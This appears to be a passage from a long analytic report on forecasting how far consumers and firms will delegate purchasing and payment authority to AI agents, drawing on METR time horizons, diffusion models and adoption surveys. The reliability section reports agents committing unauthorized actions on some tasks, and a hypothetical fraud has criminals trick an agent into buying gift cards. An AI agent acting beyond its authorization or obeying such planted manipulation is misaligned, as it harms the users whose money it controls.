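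Agents can also do some of the reorganizing. In the earlier invoice example, an agent saved $2 of a clerk's time per invoice but added $3 of work for colleagues. If the agent can rewrite the record-keeping software and remove $2 of that extra work, the firm gains $1 per invoice instead of losing $1. An electric motor couldn't help its owner redesign the factory. But the firm may still need a person to negotiate with its auditor, who doesn't have to deal with an agent.

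The most cited evidence of rapid improvement comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

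No firm would let an agent pay suppliers if it succeeded only half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring the horizon at 99 percent success would take many more tasks, all of them very short. METR expects that horizon to follow a similar trend. A simple curve gives an idea of what this would mean:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + T/H)

Here T is the length of the task and H is the 50 percent horizon. The curve is based on the assumption that a model succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as H. With a horizon of 27 hours, an agent would fail on about 0.3 percent of invoices that take a clerk five minutes each. The failure rate would roughly halve each time the horizon doubled, so at METR's pace it would fall by a factor of ten in a year. If firms were waiting only for errors to become rare enough, many could start using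 agents within a short period.

### Forecasters who expected too little

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compares 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. He finds that the public and superforecasters, who have the best record on world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

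| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | None by now (most forecasters) | None |

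The benchmark score was almost three times the forecast, and the share of work tasks was about 1.4 times the forecast. Most forecasters were right about the wider economy. These measures aren't directly comparable, and Todd scored a small set of questions, but the pattern is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. It gives forecasters a good reason to raise their estimates of what agents will be able to do, and a weaker reason to raise their estimates of what people will let them do. Even the share of work tasks measures where AI helps, whether or not people let it act on its own.

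Forecasters can also overcorrect. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a January forecast that METR's longest measured time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, one model had already reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called the software forecasts much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the original forecast, though METR had changed its tasks by then.

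### Why task length is a poor guide to authority

The pace of improvement on METR's tasks seems well established, but the time horizons are less certain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

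Equal multiples of task length also don't represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, because tasks that take between two and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI.

Models do worse on work without a checkable answer. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR also found that agents perform substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

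AI companies' internal data can show much shorter task horizons (the length of task an agent can complete at a given success rate) than a general index of AI capability implies. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's internal figures with horizons inferred from such an index. At 80 percent success, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's when the same models are compared. Naam's ratios for the best models imply that OpenAI's agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes.

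Naam's comparison probably overstates the gap for the best models. It uses an inferred horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success for September, which is about as long as the horizon METR measured at only 50 percent success in November. Even if the true horizon at 80 percent success were a quarter as long, it would still be more than 30 times OpenAI's figure.

The 0.3 percent failure rate for invoices is therefore probably too optimistic. *AI's Reliability Gap* describes a 2026 study by Rabanser and colleagues in which agents' reliability was well below their accuracy and, on some measures, did not improve as models advanced. GPT-5.5 committed medium- or high-severity safety violations, such as unauthorized actions or failures to protect personal data, on 6 percent of tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 12 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. Kapoor and Narayanan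 co-wrote the study (Berkman Klein Center, 2026), so it isn't independent support for their essay. But anyone can repeat the measurements on newer models, and a forecaster should give the new results more weight than any trend in task length.

Even heavy users of capable agents keep some decisions for people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. People still set research priorities and decide whether to deploy a system. Few firms have more skill with agents or more reason to trust them, so this is some evidence that agents will spread slowly in high-stakes decisions. It doesn't show much about routine payments, which a firm can cap and check.

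### Whether technologies now spread faster

Newer technologies have reached countries sooner after their invention. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over nearly two centuries. Countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, but this lag was about four years shorter for technologies invented a decade later. The lag ends when a technology is first used in a country, so it is weak evidence of how quickly the rest of the population follows. For agents sold online, the lag can be close to zero, except for uses that each country's regulator must approve, such as prescribing medicine.

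Van den Bulte (2000), in *New Product Diffusion Acceleration*, measured how fast 31 electrical household products spread in the United States after they arrived, using data from 1923 to 1996. A product that reached 5 percent of households in 1946 took an estimated 13.8 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its maximum adoption, while one that reached 5 percent in 1980 took an estimated 6.9 years. The speed of adoption therefore grew by about 2 percent a year. If that trend continued, a product that reached 5 percent in 2026 would take under three years.

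The causes of past acceleration make it doubtful that the trend will extend to agents. Rising purchasing power, the business cycle, demographic change and the mix of products explained almost all of the variation in speed. Products that needed a lot of supporting infrastructure, such as television, and products with competing standards, such as video recorders, spread faster than others once 5 percent of households had them. Income should matter less for agents, because a subscription costs far less than a television did in 1950. If shops and banks build payment systems for agents, agents could spread faster in the way that products needing infrastructure did, but only after the first 5 percent of households have them. Agents that pay without approval may not have reached that level. The higher q that Goodwin and colleagues found for newer electronics could have similar causes.

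Generative AI has spread quickly by one measure, reaching 53 percent of the population within three years, according to Stanford's AI Index 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor had already questioned the use of such figures for comparisons with past technologies in their original essay. They cited a 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. They also pointed out that a personal computer cost far more than access to a chatbot. The 53 percent figure shows that people will try a cheap and useful service quickly. This is good evidence that agents that make suggestions will spread fast, but not that agents that make payments will.

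### A rising ceiling can look like faster imitation

Forecasters who expect agents to spread fast often raise q. But a better agent may mainly raise the ceiling, for example because an insurer agrees to cover its mistakes. To represent this, the forecaster replaces the fixed ceiling m with one that changes over time:

adopters at time t = m(t) × F(t)

This simple version assumes that the share of newly eligible firms that have adopted immediately matches the share among firms that were already eligible. If none of the newly eligible firms have adopted at first, a higher ceiling takes longer to have an effect.

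The next table compares the earlier example, with 300 eventual adopters, p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, with two kinds of improvement. In the first, q rises to 0.50 and the ceiling stays at 300. In the second, q stays at 0.38 and the ceiling starts at 300 and rises by 20 firms a year.

| Year | Original curve | Higher q | Rising ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 26 | 29 | 29 |
| 3 | 45 | 54 | 54 |
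| 4 | 70 | 88 | 89 |
| 7 | 165 | 208 | 242 |
| 10 | 244 | 276 | 406 |
| 15 | 291 | 298 | 583 |

After four years, a forecaster can tell from the data that adoption is faster than in the original curve, but not whether the cause is stronger imitation or a rising ceiling. A survey of 200 of the 1,000 firms would still struggle to separate these explanations in year 7, when they imply adoption rates of 21 and 24 percent and the survey's standard error is about three percentage points. By year 15, one forecast is almost twice the other. If the ceiling is rising, a forecaster who fits a fixed ceiling to the early data will mistake the rise for strong imitation and predict an end to growth far too early.

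The difference also matters for the slow case. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about institutions, the ceiling for dangerous tasks may hardly rise as agents improve until rules change, and then rise in steps. The forecaster could model this by keeping m(t) flat and adding, say, 100 firms in the year when auditors are expected to accept payments without prior approval. The forecaster would also need to estimate a separate probability for the date of that decision.

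Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, offer a model designed for agents:

A(t) = N₀e^(−αt) + U(1 − e^(−βt))

A(t) is total use at time t. N₀ is the initial use that comes from novelty, which fades at rate α. U is the eventual level of use that comes from the agent's helpfulness, and β is how fast that use builds up. Total use dips if use from novelty fades faster than use from helpfulness grows. In a 12-week trial, researchers randomly assigned 850 users to three versions of a tool. β rose from 0.120 to 0.238 as the share of work that users could do inside their existing software rose from 20 to 90 percent. This directly supports the claim that agents spread faster through familiar software, but the trial was short and tested only one tool.

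The rest of the testing is weaker. The model fitted 18 months of use at one unnamed company better than the Bass model did, but the researchers fitted it to the whole series and did not test its forecasts on data left out of the fit. The paper also reports that use at that company was lowest in week 18, but putting its published estimates into its formula gives about week 5. Most of the other tests use synthetic data. The researchers acknowledge that α and β are hard to separate without both early and late observations. The model also can't represent a rising ceiling, because U is fixed.

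### Observations that would tell the cases apart

Total adoption is a poor test because agents that only suggest actions could spread rapidly in either case. The forecaster needs data on firms that already have capable agents and must decide how much authority to give them.

| Observation | Expected if spread is slow | Expected if spread is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Authority granted in the six months after a much better model appears | Hardly changes | Rises clearly, in the same firms |
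| Main reason firms give for refusing authority | Auditors, insurers, law or existing procedures | Errors, which become a less common reason each year |
| Time from buying an agent to its first payment without prior approval | Stays at a year or more | Falls to weeks as agents do more of the setup |
| New firms compared with old ones of the same size | New firms stay far ahead for years | Old firms catch up quickly |
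| Dangerous tasks compared with harmless ones | Authority grows only for harmless tasks | Authority for dangerous tasks follows within a year or two |

The comparison of new and old firms most closely resembles David's factory example. A company founded in 2026 can design its accounts department around agents, much as a growing industry could design a factory around electric motors. If old firms grant agents authority as quickly as new firms do, reorganization is probably not what limits adoption.

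Knowing why firms refused would help to separate a rising ceiling from a higher q. Suppose 40 of the firms that start letting agents make payments this year had said last year that their auditors would not allow it. Those firms have joined the pool of possible adopters, so the ceiling has risen. If most new adopters were already free to let agents pay and did so after seeing a competitor's results, imitation is the better explanation. A survey has to question the same firms every year, because a firm that has changed its mind may not remember why it refused.

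## Estimating how far consumers will delegate to agents

More than a billion people use chatbots, but few have let an AI spend their money. To forecast how many will, a forecaster can break the estimate into a chain of four shares and multiply them:

share of adults who let an agent buy without approval = a × u × s × w

Here a is the share of adults with access to an agent, and u is the share of those adults who use one. Among users, s is the share who let the agent buy things after they approve, and w is the share of that group who also let it buy without approval.

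Suppose 900 of 1,000 adults have access to an agent, 20 percent of them use one, 30 percent of users let it buy after approval, and 15 percent of those buyers let it buy without approval. That leaves 180 users, 54 who let the agent buy after approval, and 8 who let it buy without approval, or 0.8 percent of all adults. Extending access to the other 100 adults would add only one person to that last group, while raising the final share from 15 to 60 percent would add 24. A forecast of access therefore helps little in predicting how many people will let an agent spend without asking.

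Each share in the multiplication has to describe only the people who remain from the previous step. If 18 percent of adults use agents and 23 percent of all adults trust agents to pay, multiplying the two gives 4 percent who do both. That is right only if users are no more likely than other adults to trust agents to pay. If every user trusts them to pay, the correct figure is 18 percent.

Errors in u, s and w also multiply. If each could be half or double its estimate, and the errors are independent, the result could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.7 percent. But a single cause, such as unreliable agents, could push all three the same way, which would widen the range to between 0.1 and 6.5 percent.

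### Access and general use

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and over 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu. OpenAI put the figure at 1.2 billion in September 2026, and a month later Alphabet announced that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. We can't add the two figures, because many people use both.

The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming have repeatedly surveyed American adults under 65 about generative AI. About 40 percent used it in the 2024 survey, which Narayanan and Kapoor cited, and about 55 percent did by August 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. At a similar stage, about 20 percent of adults used personal computers and 30 percent used the internet. Verasight, a polling firm, found that 64 percent of American adults used AI at least monthly around the start of 2026. The firm calculated that AI spread about twice as fast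 as television and four times as fast as mobile phones.

Surveys disagree about how many adults now use AI. PPC Land (2026) reports that Edison Research found 65 percent of American adults using an AI platform weekly in May 2026, up from 52 percent in February. According to The Next Web (2026), the Pew Research Center found that 51 percent of adults don't use chatbots at all. Edison's "AI platform" may cover more products than Pew's "chatbot". Edison's 13-point rise in three months is large enough that a forecaster should wait for another survey round before extrapolating from it.

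Sixty percent of Pew's non-users, or about 31 percent of all adults, said they weren't interested. If they never change their minds, at most about 69 percent of adults will use agents. But someone who sees no use for a chatbot might still accept an agent that comes with a phone or a messaging app.

### How many people use agents

Muse is a personal agent from Meta that can operate a web browser, send email and buy things. It launched in the United States on September 8, 2026, and Americans downloaded it about 10.2 million times in 40 days, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026). Within weeks of the launch, more than 3 million people were prompting it at least once a week, according to internal data in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. If almost all of them were American, they made up about 1 percent of U.S. adults.

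Advertising explains some of the downloads. EconoTimes reports that Meta devoted an estimated 39 percent of its advertising spending to Muse in early October, up from 23 percent in September. In a Bass model, this spending would raise p, which could fall again when the campaign ends.

Morgan Stanley estimates that Muse now reaches more than 700 million people, according to 金融界's *机构：过去30天Muse全球日均下载量接近翻倍，全球覆盖超7亿用户* (2026). This is the number of internet users in the eight countries where Muse is available, so it measures access. The same article gives figures for continued use, from Morgan Stanley and the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower:

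| Days after first use | Muse users remaining, September 20 | Muse users remaining, December 4 | Facebook users remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 51% | – |
| 7 | 30% | 45% | 43% |
| 14 | 23% | 37% | 38% |

This is a large improvement in 11 weeks, and better early evidence than consumer virtual reality ever produced. Some of it may come from a change in users, because Muse reached other countries in the meantime. People can also open the app without giving it a task. Two weeks is too short to estimate the yearly abandonment rate the forecast needs, because people who stay that long usually leave more slowly afterwards.

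In December 2025, Perplexity published a large study of how people use Comet, its browser with a built-in agent. Personal matters made up 55 percent of requests to the agent, and work made up 30 percent. The two largest topics, courses and shopping for goods, together made up 22 percent, though a shopping request may end in a list of products rather than a purchase. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) notes that Comet's agent is used mostly in knowledge-intensive occupations, that agent use is higher in richer countries, and that most of the evidence comes from American platforms.

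Consumers also seem to be behind organizations. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), which analyses use of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, found the smallest shift towards agents among individual users and the largest among OpenAI's own staff. The earlier figures on automatic approval in Claude Code likewise come from people who write software, so they are a poor guide to how families will use agents to shop. Agents that people install themselves and connect to their email, such as OpenClaw, are harder to count because no single company can see all of their use.

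### What agents bought on Black Friday

More than half of shoppers used AI to choose products on Black Friday 2026, but agents placed only about one order in 6,150, or 0.016 percent, according to *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026). *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in agent orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. That is about 0.05 percent of the $40 billion in total payments Stripe processed over the same days in 2025.

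These two shares are closer than they look, because agents place larger orders. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports an average of $218 for agent orders and $98 for direct purchases among shops that use its fraud checks. At those averages, if agents place one order in 6,150, they account for about 0.036 percent of spending.

Looser definitions produce far larger numbers. Salesforce calculated that AI and agents "influenced" $14.2 billion of online sales worldwide on Black Friday 2025, according to Slashdot's *AI Helps Drive Record $11.8B in Black Friday Online Spending* (2025). A sale can count as influenced if the shopper only asked for gift ideas. Forter separates such sales from orders that an agent placed, and a forecast of how much authority consumers will delegate should use only the orders that agents placed.

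Forter found 197 times as many agent orders as in the 2025 season. If its shops resemble those behind Manic's figure, agents placed only about one in a million orders that season. Much of the growth also came from the launch of Muse, which placed 53 percent of agent orders in the week of Black Friday.

The choice of baseline strongly affects how plausible a forecast looks. In *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the chief executive of Accenture Song, a marketing and consulting business, put agents' share of Black Friday and Cyber Monday purchases at under 1 percent and thought it could reach 10 percent next year. Reaching 10 percent would take a tenfold rise from 1 percent, but about a 600-fold rise from one order in 6,150. Another 197-fold rise from that lower baseline would bring the share only to about 3 percent.

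Most of these orders probably belong under "acts after approval". Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that Muse checks with the user before making a purchase. The orders therefore provide evidence about s but hardly any about w. Designs vary across agents, however. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive steps, while Comet continues on its own once the user starts it.

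Checkout features inside chatbots now handle a smaller share of agent orders, though their use hasn't shrunk. ChatGPT and Google's agent mostly buy through protocols, which let a shop hand its checkout to the agent. Muse and several others fill in the forms on the shop's own pages. On Forter's network, the protocols' share of agent orders fell from 85 percent in the week of September 7 to 20 percent in the week of November 23. But total agent orders grew about 16-fold between early September and late November, so orders through the protocols probably almost quadrupled. A forecaster who tracked only chatbot checkouts would have missed most of the growth.

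### Why stated willingness needs discounting

*Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that, before Black Friday, 54 percent of American adults had used AI for at least one shopping task and 23 percent trusted generative AI to handle transactions for them. If the average shopper placed three orders that weekend, and each person who bought through an agent did so once, then one agent order in every 6,150 means that about one shopper in 2,000, or 0.05 percent, bought through an agent. The share of adults who said they trusted AI with transactions was more than 400 times as large.

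The comparison is partly unfair because one weekend is short, some shops block agents, and a person can trust an agent without wanting to use one. But even if ten times as many people bought through an agent over a whole year as did that weekend, the gap would still be more than 40-fold.

Surveys can overstate how far people will delegate, because respondents commit to nothing by saying yes. The questions also rarely specify the price, who pays for a mistake or whether the agent asks before acting, so one respondent may imagine approving a $10 order while another imagines an agent with free use of a credit card. Surveys can also understate delegation, because people who reject an unfamiliar product may accept it later, especially if it is switched on by default in an app they already use.

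The best way to estimate the discount is to survey people and later check what the same people did. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 say they will let an agent buy without approval within a year. A year later, 20 of them have done so, along with 8 of the 800 who said they wouldn't. The conversion rates are 10 percent and 1 percent, and total adoption is 2.8 percent. If 300 out of 1,000 say yes in the next survey, the forecast is 300 × 0.10 + 700 × 0.01 = 37 people, or 3.7 percent. That is only about a third higher than the first year's adoption, although stated willingness rose by half. The forecaster should measure the conversion rates again each year, because people who have used an agent probably predict their own behaviour better than people who haven't.

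### What persuades people to give agents more authority

Good experience with agents should matter most, but agents still make many mistakes. Visa had 22 personal agents each make 15 shopping trips for a television, a laptop or a hair appliance. Wahba reports that only 57 percent of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or failed to ask about requirements, such as whether the television had to work with a games console. At that rate, if the results are independent, a new user has about a 19 percent chance of three good trips in a row. Stripe's head of economic research told the New York Times that customers who use agents "seem to be coming back", though Stripe earns money from their payments.

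Even if an agent is reliable, people may still want to approve its purchases, because approval takes so little effort. Suppose approving an order takes 15 seconds and the shopper values time at $20 an hour, so skipping approval saves about 8 cents. On a nonrefundable $218 order, skipping is worthwhile only if the shopper would catch a costly mistake in fewer than about one order in 2,600. If refunds recover 90 percent of the loss, the threshold rises to one in 260. If the shopper also limits each purchase to $50, it rises to one in 60.

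Refunds and limits can therefore increase delegation as much as a large improvement in the agent can. OpenAI's Wallet, introduced in November 2026, already lets agents pay within limits the user sets. Muse can pay through Stripe's Link service, which hides the user's card behind a one-time number and offers free returns on eligible purchases. By the same arithmetic, people will probably first stop requiring approval for small, frequent purchases such as groceries, or for things like concert tickets that may sell out before they can respond to a request for approval.

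Liability rules for bank accounts are moving the other way. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Citi did not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts, and Bank of America wanted a person to approve any money leaving an account. Some customers had given their agents their passwords (CBS News, *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*). In November, Citi changed its terms so that anything an agent does with access given by a customer counts as the customer's own act, even if someone hacks the agent. *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) lists similar changes at other large banks, including JPMorgan and PNC.

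The banks have reason to worry about fraud, but they also have a commercial motive. Albu reports that they have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. California is now examining whether the new terms are unfair, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). A decision against the banks could raise w for millions of people at once, so the forecaster should estimate its date and probability separately.

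Default settings could have an even faster effect. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), a separate system called Sentinel allows each Muse action, blocks it or asks the user. If Meta set Sentinel to allow purchases under $20 without asking, millions of users could move up an authority level overnight. Landymore reports that Meta hopes to cover the cost of the free service with transaction fees, which gives it a reason to make buying easier. The forecast should count users as having moved up only after several completed purchases, to avoid including people who never noticed the change.

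### How a fraud could reverse adoption

Because so many orders come from one agent, Muse, a single flaw in it could harm a large share of the people who buy through agents. Even people who lost nothing might withdraw their agent's permission to buy for them after reading about the harm.

Suppose 1,000 consumers would eventually let an agent buy without approval, and that p is 0.03 and q is 0.38, as in the earlier example. By year 5, 331 of them do so. Then criminals trick a popular agent into buying gift cards for them, and 40 percent of its users withdraw permission, which leaves 199. The number in year 10 depends on whether people forgive the agent:

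| After the fraud | Users in year 10 |
|---|---|
| No fraud occurs | 813 |
| People who left are as open to adopting as those who never tried | 708 |
| People who left never return, and 40 percent of those who had not yet started never do | 488 |

If people are willing to return, the fraud delays adoption by about 1.4 years and leaves the ceiling unchanged. If they aren't, it lowers the ceiling from 1,000 to 600. Steady abandonment, by contrast, holds down the number of users every year, even without a scandal.

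In the month after the fraud, the count of users is 199 whether or not the people who withdrew permission will come back. The forecaster can find out only by following them over the next year and recording how many grant permission again.

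## Estimating how far firms will delegate to agents

A shopper who stops approving an agent's orders saves about 8 cents on each one. A company that pays 200,000 invoices a year could save hundreds of thousands of dollars if clerks stopped approving them. Firms therefore have a stronger reason than consumers to give agents authority. But delegating is harder for firms, because a finance director, a security team and an auditor may each have to agree, and one flaw can affect thousands of payments before anyone notices.

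A firm also has to decide which payments to hand over, so forecasters need to estimate depth as well as breadth.

### When delegation pays for a firm

In a threshold model, a firm adopts a technology when the gain is at least as large as the cost. Battisti, Canepa and Stoneman, in *E-Business Usage Across and Within Firms in the UK*, write the condition as:

Π ≥ P

Π is the extra yearly profit the firm expects from starting to use the technology or from using it a little more, and P is the yearly cost of doing so. For an agent that pays invoices without prior approval, a simple version is:

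n(s − rL) ≥ C

Here n is the number of invoices a year, and s is the cost of having a clerk approve one. The variable r is the chance that the agent makes a costly mistake the clerk would have caught, and L is the average loss from such a mistake. C is the yearly cost of the software, security and audit work, which is roughly the same however many invoices the firm has.

Suppose approval costs $2 per invoice, one invoice in 2,000 goes wrong at a cost of $1,000, and C is $60,000. The expected loss is 50 cents per invoice, so the firm gains $1.50 on each by skipping approval.

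| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices a year | 200,000 | 5,000 |
| Saving after expected losses | $300,000 | $7,500 |
| Fixed cost | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Yearly result | $240,000 gain | $52,500 loss |

The break-even point is 40,000 invoices a year. An agent that never made mistakes would lower it only to 30,000, so the small firm would still refuse. For small firms, cheaper setup can matter more than a better agent. If an accounting-software company built the controls into its product and C fell to $6,000, the break-even point would drop to 4,000 and the small firm would adopt.

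Larger firms are more likely to use AI. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* puts adoption at about 37 percent among American businesses with at least 250 employees, compared with 17 to 20 percent among all businesses. Fixed costs may explain only part of this difference, since large firms also tend to have more specialists and more experience with new software.

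Because firms differ so much in size, the forecaster has to choose between measuring adoption by share of firms and by share of employees. According to the trade site TechInformed, firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9 percent of American firms but have 56.2 percent of the employees. If all of these firms and no others let agents pay suppliers, adoption would be under 1 percent measured by firms and over half measured by employees.

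### Spread within a firm

The railroads Mansfield studied took years to replace steam with diesel after buying their first diesel locomotives. Battisti and Stoneman (2003), in *Inter- and intra-firm effects in the diffusion of new process technology*, found a similar delay with computer-controlled machine tools in British engineering. Use within firms lagged behind adoption across firms throughout, so many years after the tools arrived, most firms could be using them even though the tools still produced only a small part of the industry's output.

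The early internet followed the same pattern. Battisti, Canepa and Stoneman estimated from a survey of 8,173 British firms that 83.2 percent used the internet for business in 2000, but only 25.6 percent took orders or traded with other businesses through it. The other users had a basic presence or looked up information.

Depth can grow without any new firm adopting. Suppose the large firm's invoices carry different risks:

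| Type of invoice | Number a year | Expected loss per invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, from known suppliers | 120,000 | $0.50 |
| Unusually large | 60,000 | $3 |
| From new suppliers | 20,000 | $5 |

Approval costs $2, so the firm lets the agent pay only the routine invoices, which are 60 percent of the total. If better agents cut every expected loss by 80 percent, the losses on the other two types fall to $0.60 and $1, below the $2 approval cost, and the firm lets the agent pay all its invoices. The small firm still can't cover the fixed cost. In this example, fewer errors increase depth and cheaper setup increases breadth, so a forecaster shouldn't expect the two to rise together.

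Researchers disagree about why new technologies spread slowly within firms. Mansfield attributed it mainly to learning, since a firm becomes less uncertain about a technology as it gains experience with it. Battisti and Stoneman (2005), in *The intra-firm diffusion of new process technologies*, argue instead that firms extend their use of a technology as far as is profitable, and their machine-tool data were consistent with this. Jovanovic and MacDonald (1993), in *Competitive Diffusion*, note that railroads kept buying new steam locomotives long after diesel came into use, and attribute this to the cost of getting information about the new technology.

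A forecaster could compare firms that have similar invoices but started using agents at different times. If learning is the main limit on delegation, the firms that started earlier should delegate more. If profit is the main limit, the starting date should matter little, and all the firms should delegate more shortly after error rates or prices fall.

### McKinsey's 2026 survey

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries between May 4 and June 8, 2026. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, report that 40 percent of respondents from organizations with at least $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organizations the share stayed at 22 percent. The threshold model predicts this pattern if fixed costs are high, though smaller firms may also be waiting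 for vendors to add agents to software they already have.

Most of the growth at large organizations came from those that already had agents. The share using agents at all rose only from 70 to 73 percent, while the share still experimenting or running pilots fell from 43 to 33 percent. Asking only whether a firm used agents would have missed nearly all of the change.

Agents were still confined to a few parts of each organization. No more than about 12 percent of respondents were scaling them in any one function. The roughly 29 percent who were scaling agents anywhere were doing so in about three functions on average, calculated by adding up the shares for all 11 functions and dividing by that 29 percent.

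These figures don't measure how much authority firms give agents, because McKinsey defines agents as systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow", which includes an agent that stops for approval before each payment. McKinsey also sells advice on AI, and people who answer a long survey about AI probably work at firms that are more interested in it than most.

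Only 37 percent of respondents reported that AI had any positive effect on operating profit, about the same as in 2025, although 80 percent said it made them more productive. The share that attributed at least 5 percent of operating profit to AI and described its effect as significant also stayed at about 6 percent, so there is little sign that the firms that benefit are gaining more than before. If profits don't improve soon, finance directors may demand stronger evidence before they extend an agent's authority, and cancellations like those Gartner predicts become more likely.

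### Why measures of business use disagree

The US Census Bureau regularly surveys a nationally representative sample of businesses about AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the survey's latest figure as 25.0 percent. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, instead measures the share of its customers that pay for AI. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), by Ramp's economist, puts that share at 56.8 percent in October.

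| Source | What counts | Whom it covers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, reported December 2026 | Uses AI in any business function | US businesses of all sizes | 25.0% |
| Ramp, October 2026 | Paid for an AI product or service that month | US businesses that use Ramp | 56.8% |
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | Regularly uses AI in at least one function | Respondents in 97 countries, 36% from organizations with over $1 billion in revenue | Nearly 90% |

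Most of the gap probably comes from which businesses are in each sample. A restaurant with six employees counts as much as a bank in the Census figure, but is unlikely to appear in McKinsey's survey. Ramp's *Business Spending Report* (2026) acknowledges that its customers are more interested in technology than typical businesses. It also argues that actual adoption is probably higher than its figure, because the figure misses free tools and employees' personal accounts. That may be true of Ramp's customers, but it doesn't follow that the same is true of American businesses as a whole.

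Payment data can also produce low estimates. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* found that 6.5 percent of small firms that started in 2025 paid for an AI tool in their first month, up from 1.6 percent of those that started in 2023. New firms have had little time to buy anything, so the 6.5 percent isn't comparable with Ramp's figure, but the increase suggests that more firms now build AI into their work from the start.

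Changes in method also make it hard to combine these figures into one trend. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about any business function, as the Federal Reserve (2026) notes. Growth figures since then are more reliable. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts use at 17 to 20 percent between December 2025 and early May 2026, so it has risen by at least five percentage points since the spring. Ramp also changed its method in June 2026 to focus on how much firms spend, according to its *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026).

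Firms' spending on AI is very uneven. Kharazian reports that the median firm spends $16.32 per employee per month, while the top 1 percent spend a median of $10,200. That 1 percent accounts for 80 percent of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic receive from businesses in the data.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues at the Census Bureau, measures depth more directly, using extra questions that the bureau asked firms between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that 18 percent of firms used AI, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. Of the firms using AI, 57 percent did so in three or fewer functions, and 66 percent used it only to help people with tasks. So at most about a third of users, or 6 percent of all firms, could have handed any task over completely. The share that had given an agent authority was presumably smaller,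 because these figures cover all AI.

### How far to discount firms' plans

Respondents to McKinsey's 2025 survey overestimated how often AI would change the size of their organization's workforce within a year. Thirty-two percent expected a reduction, but only 14 percent reported one in 2026. Thirteen percent expected an increase, and 8 percent reported one. The 552 people who took both surveys gave similar results, so a change in who answered doesn't explain the gap.

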